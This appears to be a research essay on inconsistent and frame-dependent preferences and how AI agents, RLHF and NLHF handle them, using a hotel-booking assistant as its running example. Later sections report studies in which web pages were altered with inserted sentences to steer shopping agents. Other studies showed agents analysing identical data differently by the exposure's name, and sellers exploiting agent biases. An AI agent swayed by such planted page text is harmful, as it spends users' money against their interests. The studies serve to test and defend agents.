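If the satisfied wording only ever pushes people towards X, the 400 who chose X under the dissatisfied wording would have chosen it under either. Likewise, the 350 who chose Y under the satisfied wording would always choose Y. The company assigned the wordings at random, so these shares should hold for all travellers. About 40% always choose X, 35% always choose Y, and the other 25% follow the wording. Among the consistent travellers, the share who prefer X is:

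0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) = 53%

The method assumes that travellers are randomly assigned a wording, that the wording pushes choices in only one direction, that it does not change what people really prefer, and that people who choose the same hotel under both wordings prefer that hotel. The last assumption would fail if X's retouched photographs misled everyone. If some travellers react against the wording, the true share could be anywhere from 53% to 100%.

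This still leaves the 25% who follow the wording, and the traveller is one of them. Depending on what this group prefers, between 40% and 65% of all travellers prefer X. If some people react against the wording, the range widens to 5% to 100%.

To narrow it, Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with similar observable characteristics. Suppose half of the travellers in the experiment travel often and half only occasionally:

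| | Choose X, dissatisfied wording | Choose X, satisfied wording | Follow the wording | Consistent travellers who prefer X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent travellers | 30% | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Occasional travellers | 50% | 90% | 40% | 83% |

Four out of five people who follow the wording are occasional travellers. If people who follow the wording have the same mix of preferences as consistent people in their own group, about 73% of them prefer X (0.2 × 33% + 0.8 × 83%). An assistant whose only information was that its principal had switched hotels would then favour X.

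The result depends on the assumption that, within each group, following the wording is unrelated to which hotel a person prefers. Goldin and Reck warn that this will often be false, because people who care a lot about the decision have more reason to look past the wording. If travellers who prefer Y tend to prefer it only slightly, more of them will follow the wording, and 73% will be too high. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling, so the assumption did not hold there.

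An experiment can relax the assumption for some people. Suppose the company gives some travellers more time, and the shares choosing X under the two wordings change from 40% and 65% to 45% and 60%. Now 45% always choose X and 40% always choose Y, so 10% of travellers have become consistent, and half of them prefer X. This inference holds only if extra time makes nobody less consistent and does not change what people prefer. It also provides no direct evidence about the preferences of travellers who still follow the wording.

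All of these estimates describe groups. They could help a company choose a wording for a million customers, but for one traveller they are only a guess based on similar people. Goldin and Reck also note that on some views, people whose choices follow the frame have no preference that should count, in which case there would be nothing to estimate for them.

### When is one frame better than another?

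An assistant may be able to find a better frame without learning the whole ranking. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, describe a shopper who looks at a second page of search results only if nothing on the first is available. Suppose a site has four hotels, two on each page, and the traveller always picks the best available hotel on the page they are looking at:

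| First page | Second page | What the choices reveal |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | R and S | P is better than Q, and R is better than S |
| P and S | Q and R | P is better than S, and R is better than Q |

P and R are each better than both Q and S, so the assistant should put P and R on the first page. It can do this without ranking P against R.

This fails if the traveller takes the first hotel that is good enough. When P and R both qualify, the traveller takes whichever comes first, so changing the order won't reveal which one they prefer. Benkert and Netzer prove that enough observations can identify a best frame only when enough observations could also identify the true ranking.

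They also describe cases in which choices can never rule out any frame. This happens when distorting a ranking with one frame and then another gives the same result as using the second frame alone. One example is a person who always takes the default from two options. Another is the traveller, if the wording always determines the choice between X and Y. The assistant would not learn which wording to use, however many of these choices it watched.

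An agent can remove some frames, for instance by presenting two options with neither as the default, but it still has to list the options in some order and describe them in some words.

### Could both choices be rational?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that some framing effects are rational, because different descriptions bring out different real reasons. One of his cases is Agamemnon, the Greek king in Aeschylus's play, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and his people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

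Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational. One description makes Agamemnon's duties as a commander vivid, the other his duties as a father, and he would understand his situation less well if he ignored either.

Critics can reply that this is a conflict between reasons, not a rational framing effect. Once Agamemnon knows that both descriptions fit the same act, he should weigh his daughter's life against the expedition and reach one judgement. If he cannot, he is torn, and the description he heard last should not decide the matter. A defender of Bermúdez can answer that Agamemnon has to describe the act in some way to weigh these reasons, and that there may be no neutral description that gives both sets their proper force.

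The critics seem right that the last description heard shouldn't decide which choice counts, but Bermúdez's case is still a reason not to discard either choice too quickly. A traveller might refuse a room described as "$300 for one night's sleep" and accept the same room as "our anniversary treat". Both descriptions are accurate, and each includes a reason that the other leaves out. An assistant that used only the plainer description would miss the reason for the trip.

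This defence is weaker for X and Y, because the traveller can work out either satisfaction figure from the other. Reading about dissatisfied guests might still help the traveller imagine a spoiled weekend, which is a real reason to avoid X. Bermúdez does not claim that every framing effect is rational, so the assistant would have to find out whether this one reflects something the traveller cares about or just a misjudgment of the gap between X and Y.

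Frames might also affect the stay itself. Dalton and Ghosal argue in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* that frames matter for welfare, even though people do not control them at the moment of choice. A guest who has just read about complaints might spend the weekend noticing faults. If so, the wording affects how good the room is for that person.

### The assistant has to word the question

Asking the traveller does not solve the problem, because whoever words the question can decide the answer, even unintentionally. An assistant that copies the website's figure into its question passes on the website's influence, and the answer looks like the traveller's own decision.

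The assistant could show both figures: "At X, 92 guests in 100 were satisfied and 8 were not. At Y, 97 were satisfied and 3 were not." But this is a third frame, and the traveller's answer may depend on which figure comes first. Asking the traveller which of the two earlier choices should count doesn't settle the question either, because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, a choice between one's own choices is also made under particular conditions. If that choice deserves special authority, the reason has to come from something other than choice.

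Seeing both figures together makes a misunderstanding less likely, because the traveller can see that the same five guests in a hundred account for both gaps. The assistant can later reverse the order of the figures and see whether the answer changes. Goldin and Reck caution that the order in which people see frames can affect their choices, so a stable answer is good evidence but not proof.

Before looking at any hotels, the traveller and the assistant could also agree on a standard wording, such as the number of dissatisfied guests per hundred followed by the total price. The assistant would translate every website's description into that form before predicting the traveller's choice or asking for it. If the traveller's choices are consistent under the standard wording, a seller can no longer collect fees by redescribing the same two hotels.

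Agreeing on the wording in advance prevents anyone from picking it to favour X or Y, but the agreed wording can still favour one kind of hotel. Counting satisfied guests makes the differences between well-liked hotels look small, which helps the cheaper ones. Counting dissatisfied guests helps the more expensive ones, so a company that earns a percentage of the room price has a motive to suggest it. The assistant should at least show the traveller which hotels would have been chosen under each standard in a few past cases.

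A formal rule would leave the designer less discretion. In *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, Leland, Schneider and Wilcox define "transparent frames" for choices that involve risk or delay, prove that they are unique, and give algorithms for constructing them. Their experiment on risky choices confirmed most of their predictions about how behaviour would differ between frames. But someone still has to argue that choices made in a transparent frame are the ones that should count.

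A more cautious assistant would act only where the frames agree. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* describes the view that choices are a reliable guide to welfare only if they stay the same across contexts and over time. On this view, the assistant can rule out Z but has to leave X and Y unranked, as it would under Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

Adding more frames can only reduce this agreement, and Z's owner could exploit that by finding a single description that makes the traveller prefer Z to Y. The assistant could then no longer rank Y above Z. The assistant therefore needs to limit which frames count, for example to wordings that the traveller has accepted in advance and can answer factual questions about.

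If the assistant has to book before X and Y are settled, a refundable room would limit the harm. *Contracts with Framing* (Salant and Siegel, 2018) models buyers who can back out of a purchase once the effect of a seller's framing has worn off. The assistant could give the traveller a similar chance by sending a confirmation before the cancellation deadline, with both figures for both hotels. It shouldn't send only the figure the traveller hasn't seen, because that would probably make them switch again.

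## What does training on human comparisons do with cycles?

The language model inside the traveller's assistant has already learned from many other people's choices. Developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model towards the answers people prefer. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives each answer a single numerical score. These scores can't represent a cycle, so RLHF removes any cycle in the comparisons, and the developers may never learn that there was one.

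### One number per answer

RLHF first fits a reward model, r, which scores each answer. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that someone prefers x to y:

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]

If a developer fits this model to the traveller's 30 choices, the best fit gives each hotel as many expected wins as it actually had, which is 12 for A and 9 each for B and C. Each pair was compared ten times, so B and C get the same reward, and A's is about 0.41 higher.

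| Comparison | Share in the record | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| A over C | 40% | 60% |

The fitted model reverses the preference for C over A and loses the preference for B over C. It also fits badly, since the record is only 1.5 times as likely under these rewards as under coin tosses, compared with 19 times under the recorded shares. But the rewards look just like those of someone with a consistent ranking, so a developer who doesn't check the fit will see no sign of a cycle.

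*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that Bradley-Terry rewards rank options in the same order as the Borda count. Bradley-Terry therefore has the same fault as least squares. It can rank B first even for someone who prefers A to both other hotels.

RLHF then trains a policy, which sets the probability of each answer, to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for differing from a reference model. A number τ sets the size of the penalty. If the reference model picks each hotel equally often, the policy picks A 43% of the time at τ = 1 and 97% of the time at τ = 0.1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but still assumes one number per answer, so it also repairs cycles.

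### Can a reward model match the majority?

Training data usually pool many annotators' comparisons, so the pooled preferences may contain a cycle even if no single annotator's do. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward model can give the higher reward to the majority's choice in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any rewards in that order will work. A cycle makes this impossible for the same reason that no utility function fits the traveller's preferences.

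To find out whether there are any cycles, a developer only has to check sets of three options. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle.

Liu and colleagues simulated different mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the mixes produced a majority cycle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100%. This result assumes that there are at least three annotators, that their rankings are drawn independently, and that there is a limit to how much more popular one answer can be than another. Because of that limit, a large enough set of answers will include many that are almost equally popular, which makes cycles hard to avoid.

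Such a cycle may do no harm. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. No reward model can match all of these majorities, but a Bradley-Terry model would still rank the fourth answer first.

These estimates of how often cycles occur assume that each annotator has a consistent ranking. Liu and colleagues exclude cycles in one person's preferences because such cycles would make it "impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group". That claim is too strong, because an agent can still serve the traveller by planning ahead or using a lottery.

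### Cycles that a coarse model can't see

A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before scoring it, so two answers with the same embedding get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that the model's avoidable error splits exactly into two parts. One part arises because the embeddings don't distinguish between some answers, and the other because no single set of rewards fits the preferences that the embeddings capture.

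Two thirds of the three friends prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so their majority preferences form a cycle. If the embedding represents A and C identically, their results against B cancel out and the cycle disappears. The model then predicts an even split between A and C, even though two thirds prefer C. A finer embedding would reveal that majority, but also the cycle, which no rewards can fit.

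Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. Finer embeddings reduced the first kind of error and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at a medium level of detail. The joke and sushi comparisons come from each person's own ratings or rankings, so no individual in those data could have a cycle, and any majority cycle comes from pooling different people's preferences.

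The second kind of error can also occur without a cycle. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds around any circle of options must multiply to 1, but the traveller's multiply to 8/2 × 7/3 × 6/4 = 14. If the traveller had chosen C over A four times instead of six, there would be no cycle, but the product would still be about 6.2.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind, does without the single number. Developers train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest rival, π′:

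max over π, min over π′, of P(π over π′)

Here P(π over π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Let M(π, π′) be the average margin between those answers, meaning the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. Then:

P(π over π′) = 1/2 + M(π, π′)/2

Halving the margin and adding a half doesn't change which policy is best, so the solution is a maximal lottery. The traveller's lottery (1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C) wins half its comparisons against any hotel, whereas a policy that always booked A would lose to C 60% of the time.

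In practice, NLHF also penalizes both policies for straying from the reference. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the formula for the resulting policy. With a reference that picks each hotel equally often, it works out as follows, with rounded percentages:

| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 16% | 49% |
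| 0.1 | 44% | 20% | 37% |
| 1 | 36% | 32% | 32% |

A moderate penalty is enough to make A the most likely booking, as it is under RLHF. So using NLHF doesn't guarantee that the assistant will act on the cycle as a maximal lottery would.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without the penalty and without ties, NLHF mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats all the others. They see this mixing as a way to preserve minority views, a benefit that matters only when the preferences come from a group.

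### Giving the cycle its own numbers

Developers also need a preference model that can represent cycles. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each answer a vector and scores pairs with a skew-symmetric bilinear formula, the same form as Fishburn's φ. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and its score against another answer depends on the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next around the circle by the same amount.

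But this circle has no room for a fourth hotel, D, that beats all three. D beats only the hotels in the half-circle ahead of it, and A, B and C don't fit into any half-circle. More dimensions help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles still leave no room for such a favourite. Their own model adds an ordinary reward:

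score(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic part

A high enough reward now puts D above the other three, regardless of any cycle among them. HodgeRank makes a similar split for a fixed list of options, but here a neural network learns both parts and can apply them to new answers.

Huang and colleagues tested the models on sets of four answers, where three formed a cycle and the fourth was better than all of them. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, as the models learned to pick the best answer in the three of the six pairs that included it, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The combined model reached 75% faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate.

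These cycles were artificial, built with a method from earlier work on the General Preference Model. That work used answers rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and compared each pair on a different quality. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on a third quality. Nobody needed to hold all three preferences, so the test shows that a model can learn a cycle but doesn't show whether people's feedback contains any.

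### Training by moving around the circle

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a method that repeatedly draws a new answer, favouring those that people prefer to the current one. The final policy gives each answer a probability equal to the share of time this process spends on it in the long run.

Suppose the method uses the odds in the traveller's record, again with a reference that picks each hotel equally often. The most likely move from A is to C (55%), from C to B (58%), and from B back to A (74%). The money pump follows the same route, but these moves are only steps in a calculation, so nobody pays a fee. In the long run, A gets 40%, B gets 28% and C gets 32%.

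Koriyama and Liang show that when the non-transitive part of the preferences is small, their method and NLHF both start with a step that closely matches training on a single reward. The cyclic part enters at the second step, and later steps add little, so they suggest two rounds of training may often be enough. The cyclic part of the traveller's record is large, so the theorem guarantees less there, but the pattern is similar. After one step, the chances are 42%, 29% and 29%, close to RLHF's with τ = 1.

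### Dividing a policy among groups

NLHF may still ignore a minority when there is no cycle. Kim and colleagues point out that if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, both RLHF and NLHF without a penalty will always give that answer. Their alternative is meant to give each answer with a probability proportional to the share of people who rank it first.

Pairwise comparisons give only an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to C, so if only 40% prefer A to C, at most 40% can rank A first. The method finds this limit for each answer and sets each answer's chance in proportion to its limit.

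For the three friends, every limit is one third, so each hotel gets an equal chance. If we treat the traveller's record as a group's, the limits are 40% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. These add up to only 90% because the record breaks the triangle inequalities. The method's guarantees assume consistent rankings, so they don't apply to this record.

A small change in who is in the group can also greatly change a maximal lottery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these lotteries to compare AI models. In an invented example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, while Spanish-speaking users' majority preferences form a cycle. If 51% of users speak English, the lottery always picks model 1, but if 49% do, models 1 and 3 each have about a 50% chance.

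The robust lottery from Khalaf and colleagues instead maximizes the worst result across a range of possible mixes of users. On votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they separated the votes by language and protected the worst-off group, the robust lottery picked four models. The extra models came from disagreement between the groups, not from a cycle at the top of the pooled votes, which would have made the ordinary lottery pick more than one model too.

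### Are there cycles in real feedback?

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, and found a cycle among three of the 20 models in the pooled votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a violation of transitivity among the same three early models, but GPT-4 beat every other model in the analysis, so a developer choosing the best model could have ignored the cycle. The votes came from different people judging different prompts, so they don't show that any one person had cyclic preferences.

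Other votes depart from Bradley-Terry without forming a cycle. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes. Based on the two models' results against other models, the formula predicts 60.3%, which gets the direction of the preference right but underestimates its size.

Some developers find and remove cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes checking labels against a reward model aligned with human judgements, then correcting or down-weighting those that create contradictory cycles. It attributes cycles to near-ties, tasks with several defensible best answers, and disagreement between groups of annotators. The resulting labels agreed with human judgements 93% of the time on objective tasks, compared with 81% for labels from human annotators alone. The process also changed how people and AI systems worked together,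 so the higher agreement doesn't show how much removing cycles helped.

AI systems also label some training data, and their judgements can be cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on sets of three long answers to the same question. GPT-4o's judgements violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. *ELSPR* (2025) links such cycles to answers that are almost equally good, or that each excel at something different. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in models' own choices as a mixture of consistent orderings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues explained apparent cycles in people. A cycle in AI-labelled data may therefore not reflect the preferences of any person or group.

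None of these figures measures how often a single annotator's preferences are really cyclic. To find out, developers would need to have the same annotator repeat each comparison, as Birnbaum recommended for gambles.

### Does keeping the cycle improve results?

Models that can represent cycles have scored slightly better on general tests. Huang and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data and compared them on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick out good answers. The figures are average accuracy for each method's best version:

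| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

On Llama, allowing for cycles alone gave no improvement over Bradley-Terry. The combined model gained 0.85 points. But when Huang and colleagues removed one of its constraints in a larger version, accuracy rose by 0.58 points, so small design changes matter almost as much. The benchmark also doesn't test cycles, so the cyclic part may have helped by learning ordinary quality differences that the reward missed, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

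Using the combined model to train a chatbot produced larger gains. With Gemma as the preference model and a new training schedule, the chatbot won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% with Bradley-Terry rewards and the older schedule. But GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about what people prefer.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, applied NLHF to image generators, using real people's choices between pictures, and reported better results than existing preference-based methods. Their method also generates new images during training and trains the model against an earlier version of itself. Either feature could have improved the results even if nobody's preferences were cyclic.

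The usual measure of success can also favour repair. Kim and colleagues tested RLHF and NLHF on film rankings from 1,297 people. Against a film picked at random, RLHF's choice won 77.8% of comparisons and NLHF's won 77.1%. This measure gave RLHF an advantage, because the film with the highest Borda score also does best against a randomly chosen film. For the same reason, always booking A would win about 57% of the traveller's comparisons with a randomly chosen hotel, while the maximal lottery would win 50%. A developer who looked only at that average would choose A, even though the traveller usually prefers C to A.

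## How do AI agents now handle inconsistent users?

A model trained on other people's comparisons still has to learn what this traveller wants, either from instructions or from past bookings. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the agent matched 74% of a subject's second-round choices when given their past choices, and 71% when given written instructions. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched 65% with no information about the subject, so past choices added only 9 percentage points and instructions only 6.

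Six of the 13 lottery pairs in the first round gave each subject four chances to violate expected utility. A quarter never did, about half did once or twice, and the rest did three or four times. Ellis and Huang's estimates imply these match rates at the two extremes:

| Violations | Agent given instructions | Agent given past choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% |
| Four | 61% | 68% |

For the most inconsistent people, written instructions may be no better than telling the agent nothing, although the 65% figure is an average over everyone and could be lower for this group. The problem seems to be how people write the instructions. When Claude wrote them from a subject's choices, an agent using them matched 73%. A hotel assistant could likewise draft a description of the traveller's tastes for the traveller to correct.

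People were also poor judges of which agent to use. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is hard to distinguish from chance. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found a related mistake. They asked 300 Americans to predict how GPT-4o would choose for a user it knew nothing about. The average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose, and each person's predictions leaned towards their own choices. Someone who overestimates how closely an AI's choices match their own will delegate too much.

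Some agents were given both a subject's instructions and their past choices. When these pointed to different lotteries, agents running on Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for agents running on GPT-5.4. A traveller who writes "comfort matters most" but keeps choosing C over A might therefore get A from one assistant and C from another.

### What counts as a correct prediction?

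The match rate treats whatever the person chose in the second round as correct. That is reasonable for someone with settled preferences, but for someone without them it favours carrying out their choices over correcting them. If the traveller keeps choosing at the rates in the record, an agent that follows the more frequent choice in each pair will match 70% of choices, and an agent that uses the nearest ordering will match 63%. The first agent scores higher even though it pays $15 for trades that return it to the option it started with.

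In Ellis and Huang's data, assuming that people are consistent reduced accuracy very little. They fitted a standard economic model that gives each person one attitude to risk, and so cannot predict the violations. It matched 75% of choices, about the same as the AI. This figure averages all subjects, including those who never violated the theory, so it doesn't show that a consistent model suits the least consistent people. A fuller test would also count the fees and ask people afterwards whether they were content with what the agent had done.

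### How web pages move the agent

An agent also has to read the page it buys from. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent reads them. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put one in the cart. In some trials, ABxLab added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" under one product's name. Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products, and had 30 people make 50 choices each from the same trials.

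The table gives the change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for four of the models and for people:

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Seen first | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +16.7 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +46.7 | +32.5 | −9.2 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +48.8 | +33.8 | −2.0 | +31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +2.9 | −0.9 | +88.8 | +0.5 |
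| People | +5.0 | +9.4 | +4.0 | +9.9 |

When ABxLab also gave the two products the same rating and price, the added sentence shifted GPT-5's choices by 53 points and GPT-4o's by 62. The most effective sentence called the product a top pick of the review site Wirecutter.

An agent that knows nothing about its user has good reason to buy the better-rated product, and a recommendation can carry information. But when ratings and prices were equal, the order of the tabs significantly affected most of the models, even though it carries no information. These models usually favoured the product they saw second. The comparison with people is rough, because only the added sentence had a statistically significant effect on people.

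Cherep and colleagues then told six of the models something about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The agents chose by the stated concern and largely ignored everything else. This would remove the traveller's cycle without anyone deciding to correct it. An agent told only that the traveller loves good rooms would rank the hotels A, B, C, and one told only that the traveller dislikes walking would rank them C, B, A. Both rankings are consistent, but each leaves out half of what the traveller cares about.

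### What a sentence is worth

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how much money a sentence in a product listing can cost the user, which its effect on choice rates doesn't show. The study raised one product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. In one test, two products had the same rating and equivalent specifications, but one was listed as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers and the other as returned by 1 out of 10. GPT-4o accepted a price about 22% higher for the one listed as kept.

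Most of the other models reacted less, with the figure at about 8% for a Claude Sonnet model and zero for Llama 3.3 70B. The exception was Nova Micro, which kept choosing the first listing at more than double the price, but price had little effect on its choices in general. Rewriting a percentage as a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o. Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models, and only on headphones and coffee machines.

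The wording resembles the descriptions of hotels X and Y, except that the booking site describes both hotels the same way. An agent that reacts as GPT-4o did could lose money for a user even if the user's own preferences never depend on wording. A seller could charge the agent to switch to the product with the favourable sentence, swap the sentences, and charge it again to switch back. Buecheler and colleagues measured single choices and did not test a second trade.

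### The same numbers under another name

Newer agents can also reach different conclusions from identical data. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents made-up health records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer, and varied only the name of the exposure. The agent running on GLM-5.2 concluded in every run that alcohol caused cancer, but concluded this about COVID-19 vaccination in only 12% of runs.

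Starting from different expectations is not always a mistake, since alcohol is a more plausible cause. But Yang also found that the agents analysed the data differently depending on the exposure. Adjusting for doctor's visits and medicines that came after the exposure hid part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 settled on that analysis in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. In a second dataset, the exposure was harmless, but the same adjustment made it look harmful. Two of the agents used the adjustment there for alcohol but never for the vaccine.

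Clearer instructions helped GLM-5.2, which went from 12% to 46% when Yang specified what the agent should estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. Sensitivity to names isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same yes-or-no answers under every name in two of the three subjects Yang tested. None of the tasks involved shopping, but an assistant with low expectations of a hotel chain might interpret the same guest scores more harshly.

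### Whose inconsistency is it?

An agent can therefore replace the user's inconsistencies with its own. This can happen before it looks at a website, when it works out what the user would pay. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a person and asked them about flights, flats and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and how far the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

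The answers should agree. If a model puts the traveller's limit at $200 for A and $170 for C, and both rooms cost $150, then its direct comparison of the two offers should be that A could cost $30 more before C became the better offer. Ford and colleagues repeated each question 15 times to average out chance variation, and still found that no single set of values fitted any model's answers. For hotels, even the best fit left a typical error of 19% to 45% of the price, depending on the model.

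In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the models' answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. This resembles the preference reversals of people who choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the models may be no less consistent than the users they act for. But the offer the traveller pays for would then depend on how a developer worded a prompt.

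The problem grows if the assistant adds its own bookings to the traveller's record. If it tends to choose the hotel in the second tab, those bookings will soon look like evidence that the traveller does too. The assistant should record its own choices separately from the traveller's. It could also check itself by repeating a comparison with the hotels in the opposite order, since any change in its answer would not be due to the traveller.

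### Do the models have cycles?

In an early test for *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen, Henry and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion. The researchers then asked each model whether it wanted to remove the cycles in its answers. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5 sometimes kept them.

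This does not show that an assistant would, or should, treat a traveller's cyclic preferences the same way. Dominion has a winner, so cyclic preferences among its cards probably contain a mistake about how to win, whereas a hotel stay can be judged only by what the traveller cares about.

Later findings conflict on how consistent models are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking predicted about 94% of seven models' choices between outcomes, and that the models passed checks for transitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested that random noise around one ranking could not explain.

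The second result uses a stricter standard. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the standard requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that did so only 60% of the time would fail, even though its majority choices form no cycle. A single ranking can also predict most choices and still miss a regular pattern in the rest, so both findings may be right.

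### Would an agent notice the circle?

The closest tests measure whether an agent consults its user when it should. *AcCoRD* (2026) uses a prompt that makes the agent state, before each step, whether it is unsure of any preference that matters. If it is unsure, it must message the user instead of acting. This prompt would help with hotels A and C, where the record is close. But an agent could be sure which option the user prefers in each pair of a cycle, and so never ask.

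Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves a similar gap. Claude is meant to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but "move me to C", "move me to B" and "move me to A" are each clear. To notice the problem, Claude would have to compare the requests with each other or with the traveller's final goal, which it is also meant to consider.

An agent needs a good memory to compare a user's requests over time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether personal agents can learn how a user wants them to behave when this differs between work and private life and changes over time. No combination of the four memory systems and four models did so reliably. If a traveller wants C only when carrying luggage, an agent that forgets the circumstances may wrongly conclude that the traveller is inconsistent.

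### Sellers and other agents

No study has yet run a money pump on a user through an agent, in which the user pays for a series of trades that ends with the option they started with. Such an experiment would need people whose preferences stay cyclic when they are asked repeatedly, an agent that had learned their choices, and a series of offers with real fees. The existing evidence concerns simpler ways of losing money.

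Sellers may gain just by responding quickly. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an experiment, Magentic Marketplace, in which shopping agents favoured the first proposal so strongly that speed gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. It also notes that agents' biases are more uniform than people's, so a trick that works on one customer's agent should work on many.

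Negotiating agents have related weaknesses. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but made little use of it, and that their final deals depended more on the opening offers than on the preferences they were supposed to serve. In the simulated sales of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), users with weaker agents lost money to stronger ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) describes earlier findings that agents sometimes ignored a user's budget, which is another reason to build any limit on change fees into the payment system.

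### Agents on the market in late 2026

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can already do much of what the hotel assistant does. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they watch for apartments that fit a user's budget and preferences, and start a refund request once the user approves. They can also sign in to websites with a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In the United States, subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). When ChatGPT's connection to bank accounts launched in May, it could read balances and transactions but could not move money (The Decoder, *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account*).

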